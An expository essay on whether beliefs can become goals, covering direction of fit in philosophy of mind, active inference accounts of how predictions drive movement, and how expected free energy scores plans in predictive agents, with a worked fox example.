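# Can beliefs become goals? Predictions and desires in agents

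## What separates a belief from a goal

A belief is a mental state that represents how the world is. A desire is a state that disposes an agent to bring something about, and a goal is the thing desired. Philosophers of mind have usually treated beliefs and desires as different in kind, since evidence governs what people believe and desires move them to act. Several ideas challenge that division and raise the question of whether a belief can be a goal or become one. Some neuroscientists hold that the brain moves the body by predicting that it will move. Some philosophers hold that intending to do something is a way of believing that one will do it. Some ordinary forecasts also come true only because somebody made them.

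A thermometer and a thermostat show the difference between a belief and a goal in its simplest form. If a room is at 17 degrees and both devices display 20, the thermometer is wrong and needs repair. The thermostat is working properly: its 20 is the temperature at which the boiler will stop, and the boiler is running because the room is still too cold. The same number has a different role in each device because of the wiring. The thermometer's number depends on the air temperature, while the thermostat uses its number to control the boiler, which heats the air.

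### Two lists with the same words

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the classic version of the contrast in *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list from his wife, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If neither man makes a mistake, the two lists are the same and both match what is in the basket.

The difference appears only when something goes wrong. Suppose both lists have "butter" on them but the basket holds margarine. The detective can correct his mistake by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list, but the shopper can't correct his that way. Anscombe imagines the shopper's wife complaining about the margarine, and points out that it would be absurd for him to apologise and amend the list. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes her explanation that "the mistake is not in the list but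 in the man's performance".

An entry on the detective's list is false if the item is not in the basket. The same entry on the shopping list would only be unfulfilled, because "butter" on that list is not a claim about what the basket contains. The shopping list can still be criticized, since a goal can rest on false beliefs without being false itself. Anscombe mentions a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He comes home without it, but not because he shopped badly. If he thought that some shop there sold it, that belief was false.

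A belief differs from a goal even when both are about the future. Suppose the detective, who knows the household, writes his list the evening before instead of afterwards. His list is then a prediction, which is a belief about what someone will observe, and both lists concern tomorrow's basket. If the man buys margarine, the detective's prediction was wrong, but the wife's list was not.

### Beliefs, desires and what moves people to act

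Beliefs vary in strength. A person may be nearly certain that the shop is open but only fairly confident that it has butter. The strength of a belief is called a credence and is usually expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Desires vary in strength too, but they also differ in whether a person wants something as a means or for its own sake. If someone wants to catch the eight o'clock train in order to see her sister, catching the train has instrumental value for her. If she wants to see her sister for no further reason, the visit has terminal value for her.

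*Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief* (Cox, 2020) examines the view that an instrumental desire consists at least partly of the desire and the means-end belief that explain it. If a woman wants to catch a train to see her sister, her desire to catch it would then consist partly of her desire to see her sister and her belief that the train goes there. When she learns that the train is cancelled, she stops wanting to catch it, but she still wants to see her sister. Beliefs create and remove instrumental desires in this way every day, and there is nothing puzzling about it.

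David Hume held that a desire, unlike a belief, has no "representative quality" that would make it a copy of something else. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum summarise the modern Humean theory of motivation in three claims: explaining an action taken as a means to something requires both a belief and a desire, desires do not reduce to beliefs, and only desires have motivational force. "Desire" here covers urges such as thirst, but also approval, preference and the judgement that an action would be admirable or dutiful, so long as these favour something and help to move the agent.

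Michael Smith gave the theory its best-known defence in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). He argues that having a reason that actually moves one to act is, in part, having a goal, and that having a goal is being in a state that the world must come to fit. Desires are the only states of that sort, so every motivating reason includes a desire. The argument depends almost entirely on the notion of fit.

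### Which side gives way

Philosophers call the contrast between the two lists a difference in direction of fit. John Searle and Mark Platts developed the idea under that name in the 1970s; Anscombe did not use the phrase. If a belief doesn't match the world, the belief should change (mind-to-world fit), but if a desire doesn't match the world, the world should change (world-to-mind fit). The difficulty is that "should" may state a norm or loosely describe what tends to happen.

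If direction of fit is read as a norm, it applies unevenly to beliefs and desires. Platts's formulation, which Sobel and Copp note he did not endorse, was that beliefs should change to fit the world while the world, "crudely", should change to fit our desires. The qualifier is needed because every false belief is at fault, whatever it is about, but nobody thinks the world ought to change to suit a desire to commit murder. It is also unclear which norm is meant. Lloyd Humberstone, in *Direction of Fit* (1992), observed that a false belief might do a person a great deal of good and still be mistaken, which counts against defining the norm as usefulness. Yon, Heyes and Press come close to that definition in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, where they write that it is adaptive for agents to adjust their beliefs to the world, and adaptive for agents when the world matches their desires.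 That is a fair rule of thumb for a cognitive scientist, and it covers states of which the agent is unaware, but an animal may well benefit from a false belief.

Smith's account of direction of fit does not rely on norms. Let *p* stand for any statement, such as "the road is dry". A belief that *p* tends to disappear when the agent seems to perceive that *p* is false. A desire that *p* tends to persist, and disposes the agent to make *p* true. An observer could in principle check direction of fit, on this account, by seeing whether the state persists after such a perception.

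The weak point is the expression "a perception with the content that not-*p*". In ordinary English, someone who perceives that the road is wet is right about it, but Smith explained, in correspondence that Humberstone reports, that he meant only how things appear to the agent. Sobel and Copp show that he needed this reading and that it does not save his account. A fact that nobody notices doesn't change anyone's beliefs, so the account needs some mental state to bring the fact to the agent's attention. If that state is a belief that not-*p*, the account defines belief in terms of belief. If it is only an appearance, the account gives wrong results, because people often discount appearances. For example, a driver on a hot day sees what look like puddles ahead but never stops believing that the road is dry.

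A functionalist, who holds that a state is what it is because of what it does, might answer that the appearance must incline the driver at least slightly to believe the road is wet, or it would not have the content "wet road". Sobel and Copp reply that an experienced driver feels no such inclination. They add the cases of Fred, who grants that the black clouds look like rain but remains sure that it will stay dry, and Jim, who would go on believing that 2 + 2 = 4 however things appeared to him. By Smith's test, these convictions seem not to be beliefs.

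Some desires also cause difficulty because they behave like beliefs. Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers, but only while they are winning. When they start to lose, her wish that they do well disappears, as a belief would. Smith had suggested elsewhere that betting could reveal awkward desires, since a person who wants something will be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery with that thing as the prize. This test doesn't work for Sue, because she wants her team to beat its opponents in a real contest and a victory awarded as a lottery prize wouldn't satisfy her.

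Sobel and Copp try two repairs to the definition. The first makes the new state a perception that the agent takes as evidence against *p*. But to take something as evidence against *p* is to believe that it counts against *p*, so the definition is circular again. The second lets the new state be any state with the content that not-*p*. But then a desire to see Paris, which should persist, gives way to a settled contentment with never having seen it, and an intention to go there gives way to a new desire not to go. They conclude that belief and desire probably do differ in what they do, but in many ways at once, including the inferences they enter into. Smith had conceded something similar by treating talk of fit as shorthand for whole packages of dispositions.

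Humberstone tried to rescue the normative reading by locating the norm in the agent's own higher-order intentions. Write B*p* for believing that *p*, W*p* for wanting *p*, ¬ for "not", and a stroke for "given that". Then believing involves the background intention

Intend (¬B*p* / ¬*p*),

that is, the intention not to believe *p* if *p* is false, and wanting involves

Intend (*p* / W*p*),

the intention that *p* come about if one wants it. The formulas capture the mirror image nicely. They also imply that a man with a craving he detests intends to satisfy it, which he may not. Humberstone saw this and allowed that "intend" was too strong a word, without supplying a better one. And an intention is itself something that the world has to fit, so the account explains one direction by presupposing the other.

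A more modest norm works better. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, criticises both Smith and Humberstone and defines belief and desire by their normative relations. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes and defends the definition of desire, on which a state is a desire that *p* if, should *p* not be the case, the state gives the agent a subjective reason to make it the case. A subjective reason is one that holds from the agent's own standpoint. If there is no butter in the basket, wanting butter there gives the agent a reason to get some, but having believed that there was butter there does not. We no longer have to say that the world ought to satisfy the murderous desire, because other reasons can outweigh the one it gives. The definition also fits Sue's case, because it doesn't require a desire to last for any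 minimum time.

Gregory's definition leaves one of Sobel and Copp's objections standing. They argue that normative accounts reverse the order of explanation. Murder is wrong because of the sort of killing it is. Similarly, if wanting butter gives a person a reason to fetch it and believing there is butter does not, some prior difference between wanting and believing must explain why. Gregory's definition may therefore pick out the right states without explaining what makes them beliefs or desires. This limits its use for deciding whether beliefs can become goals, since the answer depends on how the states work. Smith's account tries to describe how they work, but it defines desire by two dispositions, to persist against contrary appearances and to move the agent, and gives no reason why the second could not occur without the first. A state that yields to evidence and also drives action would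 be neither a belief nor a desire in his sense.

### States that describe and direct at once

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that such double-sided states exist and that they came before beliefs and desires. The name comes from the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. She defines the two sides by their proper function, not by whether the state or the world should change when they don't match. A proper function is, roughly, what a type of thing has been doing that explains why it keeps being reproduced. The eyeblink reflex, for example, has the function of keeping foreign matter out of the eye, even though most blinks keep nothing out. A representation is directive when its function is to guide whatever uses it into producing the state of affairs it represents, as a blueprint guides a builder. It is descriptive when that state of affairs must already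 hold for the user, guided in the normal way, to succeed. For example, the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help keep someone dry in the normal way only if the umbrella is there.

When a hen finds food, she calls to her chicks. The call is directive because its function is to bring them to the spot, and it is also descriptive because it works only if there is food there. Millikan thinks that describing it as a belief plus a desire would credit the chick with too much. An animal that uses pure descriptions needs a store of goals and some capacity for practical inference to combine those goals with the descriptions. The chick needs neither, because the call leads directly to walking. A honeybee's dance works in the same way, and changes in the nectar's location produce matching changes in where the other bees fly.

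On this view, states dedicated to facts and states dedicated to goals developed later from a single older kind that did both jobs, and people still have some states of the older kind. Someone who tells a child "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is both describing a custom and enforcing it. Millikan also counts human intentions as states of the older kind. A brain that already represents what its owner is going to do, in order to guide action, can use the same representation to plan around that future. Making a second copy would waste space.

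The hen's call describes one thing (food here) and directs another (come here), whereas an intention describes and directs the same thing, such as that I go to Paris. Huw Price allowed for the first sort in 1989, when he replied to Smith that even if no belief that *p* is a desire that *p*, a belief that *p* might still be a desire that *q*. The second sort faces a harder objection, which *Against representations with two directions of fit* develops. Suppose that a single representation has both directions of fit, that its content is "there are bananas in the basket", and that there are none. The representation should change to match the world, and the world should change to match the representation. If both change, the content becomes "there are no bananas in the basket", but the basket now has bananas in it, so both must change again, and so on forever.

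The regress is a good reason not to define two-way states by what ought to change, but it is less clear that it applies to Millikan's account. The regress relies on reading the double direction as requiring both the state and the world to change. But a woman who intends to go to Paris and finds herself still at home can restore the match by either leaving or dropping the plan. Millikan also defines the two roles as jobs that one state performs for different systems that use it, one of which controls the legs while the other makes plans for next week.

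Another worry is that too many states count as two-way. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if simple representations are two-way states, then theories that ground content in biological function, such as Millikan's, entail that all representations are. Beliefs would then be two-way states as well, and the label would not distinguish some representations from others. We can at least limit what counts as directive. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, accepts that one state may both carry information and shape behaviour, but points out that many things shape what a system does without representing a goal. The beating of the heart distributes oxygen, for example, but we wouldn't describe it as an instruction to do so. Ward's test is whether the state can contribute to its outcome through different behaviours. A shopping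 list passes because a shopper can get the items on it in many ways. The setting on a thermostat that can only switch one boiler on and off is a much more doubtful case.

### Three questions

"Can beliefs become goals?" runs together three questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

One question is whether a goal is simply a kind of belief. Humeans say it is not. Minds sometimes adapt to the world and sometimes adapt the world to themselves, but this doesn't prove the Humeans right. As Junker and colleagues point out, an opponent of Hume can accept both directions of fit and hold that some beliefs have the second. The two sides disagree about whether a belief ever moves an agent without a separate desire behind it.

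A representation made for predicting can also become a target if someone uses it differently. If the shopper loses his wife's list and shops from the forecast that the detective wrote the evening before, the words on the paper stay the same, but any mismatch with the basket is now the shopper's mistake. A Humean can accept this, since some desire presumably led the shopper to follow the forecast. Whether a brain, or any other system that predicts, could make the same switch without such a desire is a separate question.

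The last question is whether a belief can cause a new desire, where the two are separate states. Beliefs clearly can cause instrumental desires, as the cancelled train example shows in reverse. The question is harder for terminal desires. Someone who has long expected to become a doctor, because everyone around her expected it, may find that she wants to be one. If she wants it only as a means to something else, the desire should go away once she stops believing that medicine will get her that other thing. If she still wants it for its own sake, even after she has stopped expecting it to happen, then the expectation has produced a desire that no longer depends on it.

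## How a prediction can move a body

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and works to reduce the difference between the predicted signals and the actual ones. It can do this by revising the prediction, as it does in perception, or by moving the body until the senses deliver what it predicted. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues extended the theory to movement as active inference, which holds that every voluntary movement begins as a prediction. If they are right, the brain can use a single representation as both a prediction and a target.

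### From a predicted sensation to a raised arm

*Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) works out the details for the muscles and the spinal cord. The predictions concern proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, which depends on receptors in the muscles, tendons and joints.

Suppose a woman is about to raise her arm from her side. Her brain predicts the signals her muscles would send if the arm were up. This prediction travels to the spinal cord, where it meets the signals the muscles are actually sending, and the two don't match. The mismatch excites the motor neurons, which make the muscles contract, and the arm rises. As it rises, the incoming signals get closer to the predicted ones. Once they match, no error is left to drive the movement.

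The knee jerk uses the same kind of circuit. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the thigh muscle suddenly stretches, its receptors send a signal that doesn't fit the prediction, and the leg kicks. The tap changes the incoming signal while the prediction stays the same. A voluntary movement starts with a change in the prediction instead, but the spinal circuit responds in the same way, just as a thermostat switches on the boiler whether someone opens a window or turns up the dial.

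In *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025) explain that a "prediction" in this sense is what the brain's model implies about the signals arriving now, and need not be about the future. When the movement starts, the woman's prediction is false, because it fits a raised arm and her arm is still down. She doesn't consciously believe the prediction, since she knows where her arm is.

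In the older theories of movement that Adams and colleagues oppose, the brain starts with a desired outcome, calculates the muscle commands that would produce it, and then uses a copy of those commands to predict how the movement will feel. In their own account, a proprioceptive prediction specifies how the finished movement will feel, rather than what each muscle is to do, and the reflex produces the contraction. They cite experiments in which half a second of electrical stimulation to a monkey's motor cortex moved its arm to a particular place, wherever the arm had started. Different starting points require different contractions, so the stimulated cells seem to specify the destination. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the method is controversial, because such stimulation is unnatural and may override the cortex's normal output.

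Their main evidence is anatomical. In the visual system, backward connections, which run from higher areas to lower ones, differ from forward connections. For example, the backward ones spread more widely and tend more to adjust activity in other cells than to drive it. On most of these measures, the connections that descend from the motor cortex resemble the backward ones, which carry predictions if predictive processing is true of vision.

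This is decent evidence that the descending signals are not simple commands, but it doesn't establish that they are predictions. In threshold control theory, a close rival, the details of contraction are also left to the reflexes. The brain sets the muscle length at which a reflex begins to act, and this threshold is not a prediction. In both theories the brain specifies an outcome, but they differ on whether the specification is a kind of belief.

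### How precision decides which side gives way

The signals from the woman's muscles also travel to her brain, where they are evidence that the arm has not moved. If the brain gave that evidence full weight, it would drop the prediction and the arm would stay down. Active inference therefore uses precision, the weight given to a prediction or a signal, to determine whether the prediction or the body changes. Formally, precision is the inverse of variance.

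Suppose the brain predicts an arm angle of 60 degrees while the senses indicate 20. The brain's best estimate is an average of the two, weighted by precision:

estimate = *w* × predicted angle + (1 − *w*) × sensed angle,

where *w* is the prediction's share of the total precision. If the weights are 9 to 1 in favour of the prediction, the estimate is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 degrees. The estimate has hardly moved from the prediction, and it is still 36 degrees away from what the senses indicate. The arm must move to close that gap. If the weights are 1 to 9, the estimate is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20 = 24 degrees. The brain has practically given up the prediction, and there is little left for the arm to do.

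When the prediction of 60 degrees outweighs the evidence 9 to 1, it counts as a desire by Michael Smith's test, because it persists despite contrary appearances and moves the agent. When the weights are reversed, it changes to fit the evidence, as a belief would. The content is the same in both cases, so changing the weights is enough to turn a description into a target.

The weighting can move the arm only because the prediction error is connected to a muscle. A brain with the same weights but no reflexes would remain wrong about the arm. High precision makes a prediction resistant to revision, but such a prediction may produce either an action or an illusion, depending on how the error is connected to the body.

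Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, simulated the effect of the weighting. They gave a simple agent the prior belief that a force inside it would briefly rise. A prior is the probability an agent gives to something before it has the current evidence. They then varied the sensory attenuation, which is how far the precision of the agent's senses fell during the movement. At an attenuation of 6, on a logarithmic scale, the agent produced the force it expected. At 2, the evidence that nothing was happening suppressed the expectation. They describe this result as a failure to move. However, when they tested the whole range of settings, a value of 2 gave about half the maximum movement, so movement declines gradually as attenuation falls.

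They compare the failed movement with choking in professional sport, where players who attend closely to a practised movement become unable to perform it. On their account, attention raises the precision of the signals from the limb, so the evidence that the limb is not yet moving outweighs the prediction that it is.

The simulated agent does not represent its own reflexes. It attributes its sensations to causes, some of which an observer would call the agent's own actions. When it predicts a force, its reflexes produce that force, but the agent does not represent this connection. The mechanism is therefore quite different from making a forecast in order to make it come true.

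Yon and colleagues object that the theory implies people are insensitive to their own movements while making them. A single state that serves as both belief and desire cannot represent both that a person's hand is by her side and that she wants it to be holding a mug. Yet people reaching for something can see an unexpected disturbance and correct for it mid-movement. A defender can reply that the brain turns down signals from the muscles but not from the eyes, or that it turns down the muscle signals only at some levels of processing. In either case, the brain could keep an accurate record of where the hand is alongside the prediction of where it will end up. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels may not separate beliefs from desires, but they deny that the whole brain could work that way.

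### Ideas that produce movements

The idea that expecting a movement can cause it is much older than active inference. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James held that every idea of a movement tends to produce that movement, and fully produces it unless a competing idea prevents it. His example is getting out of bed on a freezing morning. A man may lie there for an hour arguing with himself, then find that he has got up without deciding to. He had been thinking of getting up all along, and the thought took effect when he happened to stop thinking about the cold.

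This view, known as ideomotor theory, is a common explanation of why the pointer on a Ouija board moves although nobody at the table feels that they are pushing it. Parr and colleagues restate the explanation in terms of active inference, saying that the sitters expect the movement strongly enough for their reflexes to fulfil the expectation. The case bears on whether beliefs can become goals, because a sitter may not want to move the pointer and may even be trying not to.

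The idea of an effect can produce an action only if the person has learned which action has that effect. Elsner and Hommel tested this in *Effect anticipation and action control* (2001). Participants first pressed two keys many times. One key always produced a high tone and the other a low one. Later, they had to press a key when they heard a tone. They responded faster when the correct key was the one that had produced that tone than when the pairing was reversed. The link they had learned from action to effect also worked from effect to action.

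This supports James's claim that thinking of an effect can prepare an action. It doesn't show that the thought is enough to cause the action, since the participants had agreed to press keys and heard the tones instead of merely expecting them. Imagination is harder to explain. One study is titled *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement*, yet someone who imagines raising an arm usually keeps it still. James would say that another idea is holding the movement back, and a proponent of active inference would say that the prediction has too little precision. Both may be right, but in each explanation, whether the person moves depends on something other than the content of the prediction.

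### Why one's own touch feels weaker

If the brain must turn down its senses to move, people should feel the results of their own movements less strongly. The force-matching task tests this. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (Valè, Tomić and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design. A motor presses a lever on the participant's left index finger, and she then has to reproduce the force. In one condition, she presses on the lever with her right index finger. In the other, she uses her right finger to adjust a device that controls the motor, so she still controls the force on her left finger but does not push on it directly.

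Wolpe, Ingram and colleagues (2016), in *Ageing increases reliance on sensorimotor prediction through structural and functional differences*, gave the task to adults aged 18 to 88 and analysed the results of 322. When participants pressed directly, they exceeded the target by an average of 1.198 newtons, about the weight of a small apple. When they used a slider, the average excess was only 0.052 newtons. The effect appeared in 98% of participants and increased with age as sensitivity to force declined, as one would expect if the brain relies more on prediction when its senses are less precise.

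The effect is strong, but both theories of movement can explain it. In Brown and colleagues' active inference model, the loss of sensory precision makes people less certain how hard they are pressing. The model assumes that people report the low end of the range they consider likely, so greater uncertainty makes the force seem weaker and they press harder. In Valè and colleagues' model, the brain issues a motor command, uses a copy of it to predict the touch, and uses that prediction to reduce the sensation. Valè and colleagues predicted that this extra step would add noise, and the forces did vary more from trial to trial when people pressed directly. But lower sensory precision might also make the forces vary more, so this result probably doesn't show which theory is right.

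Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert (2006), in *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive*, found the weakening even when the fingers unexpectedly failed to make contact, so it does not depend on the person judging afterwards that the touch was her own. Brown and colleagues argue against the command-copy theory by pointing out that touches applied by an experimenter also feel weaker during a movement, and even up to 400 milliseconds before it starts, although no copy of a command could predict them. However, *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena* treats the general dulling of touch in a moving limb as a separate effect from the weakening of self-touch, and reviews studies in which the weakening of self-touch shrank or vanished when the experimenters moved the hands apart. A specific prediction that one finger is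 about to touch the other would depend on the distance between the hands, but a general reduction in sensory precision would not obviously do so.

Force matching is therefore good evidence that people predict the sensations their actions will cause, but poor evidence that those predictions cause the actions. A brain that issued commands and then predicted their effects would produce much the same results.

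### Apathy and weak predictions

A more direct test would be whether people with weak predictions act less. Williams and Rowe (2025), in *Apathy as a failure of active inference*, propose that this happens in apathy, a loss of goal-directed action common in dementia and other brain disorders. On their account, actions seem unnecessary to apathetic people. If a person has only a vague expectation of how things will be after she acts, that expectation differs little from how things are already, so there is no large prediction error for action to remove. The usual explanation is instead that apathetic people find actions undesirable, because they value rewards less or are more averse to effort.

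Supporting evidence comes from a game in *Apathy Is Associated With Reduced Precision of Prior Beliefs About Action Outcomes* (Hezemans, Wolpe and Rowe, 2020). In it, 47 healthy adults pressed a force sensor to roll a ball to a target on a screen. On 320 of the 1,080 trials, the ball disappeared soon after it set off, and participants marked where they thought it would have stopped. Their marks were much too close to the target. On average, someone whose ball went 100 pixels past the target would have marked it only about 30 pixels past. The researchers used the size of this bias to work out how precise each person's prior was.

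People with less precise priors scored higher on the part of an apathy questionnaire that deals with initiating behaviour (a correlation of 0.37), but not significantly higher on the emotional and social parts or in total. Williams, Naessens and colleagues (2025), in *Apathy as a Loss of Prior Precision in the Bayesian Brain*, registered their plans in advance and repeated the experiment with 50 healthy adults aged 50 to 85, five of whom they excluded. This time, people with weaker priors had higher total apathy scores (a correlation of 0.42). They measured only the bias, which depends on the precision of a person's senses as well as of their prior, so a small bias could come from unusually good evidence about the ball. However, the earlier study had estimated the two precisions separately and found no link between sensory precision and behavioural apathy.

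Hezemans and colleagues acknowledge that their two correlations in healthy volunteers can't show that weak priors cause apathy. Another of their findings is awkward for the theory, because offering money made participants more accurate but made their priors less precise relative to their performance. They suggest that a less precise prior helps people learn from their mistakes. That is reasonable, but it means that a stronger incentive does not always come with a more precise prediction.

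The optimistic belief may also be the product of a desire. The participants were trying to hit the target, and people who care about hitting it may be more inclined to think that they did. Apathetic people would then show less bias because they care less. The experiments measure where people thought the ball went and how apathetic they are, and neither measurement shows whether the desire or the belief came first.

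### Movement without position sense, and action without movement

Some people who lose proprioception can still move, which seems to be a problem for a theory in which movement depends on comparing predicted muscle signals with real ones. Parr and colleagues discuss patients with diseases that inflame the nerve cells carrying signals from the muscles. When these patients hold out their arms and close their eyes, their limbs may make smooth, wavering movements that they did not intend. Parr and colleagues propose that vision normally makes up for the missing signals, and that without it, small fluctuations in the descending predictions pass unchecked to the muscles.

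That explains the wavering quite well, but accurate movement is harder to explain. In *Manual motor performance in a deafferented man* (1982), Rothwell and colleagues described a patient who had lost feeling in his hands but could trace shapes in the air with his eyes closed. He could not write with a pen or fasten his shirt buttons, so he badly needed the missing feedback for everyday tasks. But when he traced shapes, his brain must have been sending signals that already had roughly the right size and timing, because the reflex had no muscle signals to compare with a prediction and no point at which the error would reach zero. Those signals can still be called predictions, but in this man they did what motor commands do in the older theories, without the reflex that was supposed to convert predictions into commands.

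The account of the raised arm doesn't apply to mental actions, because they don't require any muscle to contract or any sensation to change. Metzinger (2017), in *The Problem of Mental Action*, gives the examples of doing a sum in one's head, deliberately concentrating on an object and trying to recall a series of images. He distinguishes these from mind wandering, which people cannot stop at will while it is going on.

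Metzinger's solution is that the brain predicts a gain in knowledge. Someone who adds 17 and 26 does not predict the answer, since then she would not need to work it out, but she may predict that she will know it. He suggests that, until she knows the answer, this prediction controls how strongly different parts of her brain influence one another. He describes the start of an action as a useful form of self-deception, because the brain represents the goal as already reached.

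The idea that a prediction makes itself true is convincing for the arm because anatomists can trace the reflex arc and physiologists can show that it reduces the mismatch between one signal and another. Metzinger applies the same idea to mental action but offers no comparably well-understood circuit that turns "I will know the sum" into the steps of an addition. Mental action may well work by prediction, but the evidence from muscles and reflexes gives little reason to think so.

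### Where the prediction comes from

Through this mechanism, a prediction can act as a command to move the body. If the brain predicts precisely enough that the arm is raised, and gives less weight to evidence that it isn't, a reflex will raise the arm. The mechanism doesn't explain why the brain predicted a raised arm. A woman sitting at a table might reach for her glass or her book, and her reflexes would carry out either prediction equally well.

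Adams and colleagues don't explain where prior beliefs come from, beyond saying that some are innate and that people learn most of them during development. They also say that prior beliefs about "desired trajectories" replace the costs that other theories use to choose between movements. The word "desired" needs explaining, because a person can have learned to expect many different movements of her arm and want only one of them now. Parr and colleagues suggest that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help to select among possible movements, and that a loss of confidence in the selection may account for the lack of movement in Parkinson's disease. They suggest where the choice may take place, but not the standard by which one movement is chosen over another.

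Junker and colleagues review arguments by critics of predictive processing who think that the standard for comparing options has to be value. If an agent represents how good each outcome would be as well as how likely it is, she can compare the glass with the book directly. With predictions alone, she would need a long list of expectations about what she does in every possible circumstance, including when she is thirsty, halfway through a chapter, or both. In later versions of active inference, the agent avoids needing this list by scoring whole plans, using a quantity called expected free energy, before sending any prediction to her muscles.

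## Two ways to build a goal into a predictive model

Engineers who build agents around predictive models give them a standard for scoring plans in two main ways. One is to add the goal to the model as a prior, so that the agent expects, in a technical sense, to get what it is meant to seek. The agent then picks the plan whose predicted results are closest to that expectation. The other is to keep the model's predictions accurate, assume that the agent has succeeded, and infer what it probably did. Both methods treat choosing as a kind of inference, and both sometimes lead to an action that nobody who wanted the goal would take.

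### A goal stored as an expectation

Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, describe the standard active inference agent. Its model consists mainly of three matrices, or tables of numbers. Matrix A holds the probability of each observation in each state of the world. Matrix B holds the probability of moving from one state to another, for each action. C holds the preference distribution, a probability distribution over observations in which the most probable ones are those the agent should seek. (Strictly, C stores the logarithms of these probabilities.)

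Suppose the agent is a simulated fox looking for food. In its matrix A, a fox that has found food will taste food with probability 1. Its matrix B contains the chances of finding food by hunting rabbits, by searching dustbins and by digging up a store it buried earlier. In C, tasting food has a probability of 0.9. This number represents the fox's preference for tasting food, not how often it eats, so a fox that eats one day in three could have the same C. Even so, *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) classes preferred outcomes as "prior beliefs".

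Experience affects the matrices differently. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, explain that the agent revises A and B as it learns, whereas the designer usually has to fix C in advance. After several failed hunts, the fox lowers the probability in B that hunting brings food, but the 0.9 in C stays where it was. (Some versions of the theory let the agent learn C too.)

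The score for plans, expected free energy, comes from a formula for perception. When an agent perceives, it looks for the state of the world that best explains its observation. Active inference describes this as reducing the variational free energy:

F = E[ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)].

Here *s* is a state and *o* is an observation. Q(s) is the agent's current estimate of the state, P(o, s) is the probability its model assigns to the state and the observation together, and E is an average over Q(s). F is never smaller than −ln P(o), which measures how surprising the observation is under the model. The two are equal when Q(s) equals P(s | o), the probability the model assigns to the state given the observation.

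Planning requires two changes. The observations haven't arrived yet, so the average has to cover every observation that the model predicts under the plan. The probability of an observation according to the model also gives way to its probability according to C. The result is

G(plan) = E[ln Q(s | plan) − ln P(s | o) − ln P(o | C)].

By Bayes' rule, the first two terms equal ln Q(o | plan) − ln P(o | s), provided that the agent's inferences are about right. Substituting them gives the usual form:

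G(plan) = KL[Q(o | plan) || P(o | C)] + E[H(P(o | s))].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. It is the sum of Q × ln(Q/P) over all observations, and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Torresan and colleagues call this term risk. The other term, ambiguity, uses the entropy H, a measure of uncertainty. It is large if the plan leads to states in which the agent can't tell what it will observe, as in a dark wood. If the agent still has to learn A or B, further terms improve the score of plans that would teach it something about them.

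Finally, the softmax rule turns scores into probabilities:

P(plan) = exp(−G(plan)) / Σ exp(−G(plan′)),

where the sum runs over all the plans. If one plan's score is lower than another's by 1, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. Designers often divide G by a number called the temperature first, and a low temperature makes the choice more decisive.

The goal enters this derivation when P(o | C) replaces P(o), and nothing in the theory of inference requires that replacement. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge other ways to construct the score, including one whose agents do not seek information, but they keep their own because they want to model curious agents. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) partly connect the score to inference. They prove that ordinary free energy minimisation yields G, plus a cost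 for changing one's beliefs, if the model contains the preference distribution and three additional priors. These priors favour plans with uncertain results, states that produce clear observations, and observations that teach the agent about its model. Planning and perception then become the same calculation. But Nuijten and colleagues chose the additional priors because they yield G, and no observation could show that any of them is false.

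### A fox that passes up a certain meal

Suppose hunting gives the fox food with probability 0.3, searching dustbins with probability 0.8, and the buried store with certainty. The fox always knows whether it has food, so there is no ambiguity and G is just the divergence from the preferred probability of 0.9. For the dustbins, G is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.044.

| Plan | Chance of food | G | Softmax probability |
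|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt rabbits | 0.3 | 1.03 | 16% |
| Search dustbins | 0.8 | 0.044 | 43% |
| Dig up the store | 1.0 | 0.105 | 41% |

Lower scores are better, so the fox chooses the dustbins over the certain meal in the ground, even though the dustbins leave it hungry one time in five. The dustbins score lower because the divergence between 0.8 and 0.9 is smaller than the divergence between 1 and 0.9.

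Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, divide G in a way that shows where this comes from. When there is no ambiguity, G equals the expected surprise of the results according to C, minus their entropy. The expected surprise is 0.105 for the buried store and 0.545 for the dustbins. An agent that maximised utility, with ln P(o | C) as its utility, would compare only these figures and dig up the store. But searching the dustbins has an uncertain result, with an entropy of 0.500, and subtracting this leaves 0.044. The same 0.500 is the information the fox would gain by finding out whether the dustbins had food, so in effect the fox gets credit for resolving uncertainty it could have avoided by going to the store.

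According to Sajid and colleagues, an agent that maximises reward tries to spend all its time in the best state, while one that matches a distribution divides its time between states in proportion to their preferred probabilities. Matching makes sense for some goals. An animal that ate all day would never drink or sleep, and a distribution can specify how much time each activity should get. Da Costa and colleagues add that a plan with uncertain results can keep an agent's options open. Neither argument justifies matching for the fox, which doesn't need to spend time hungry and gains no options from an empty dustbin.

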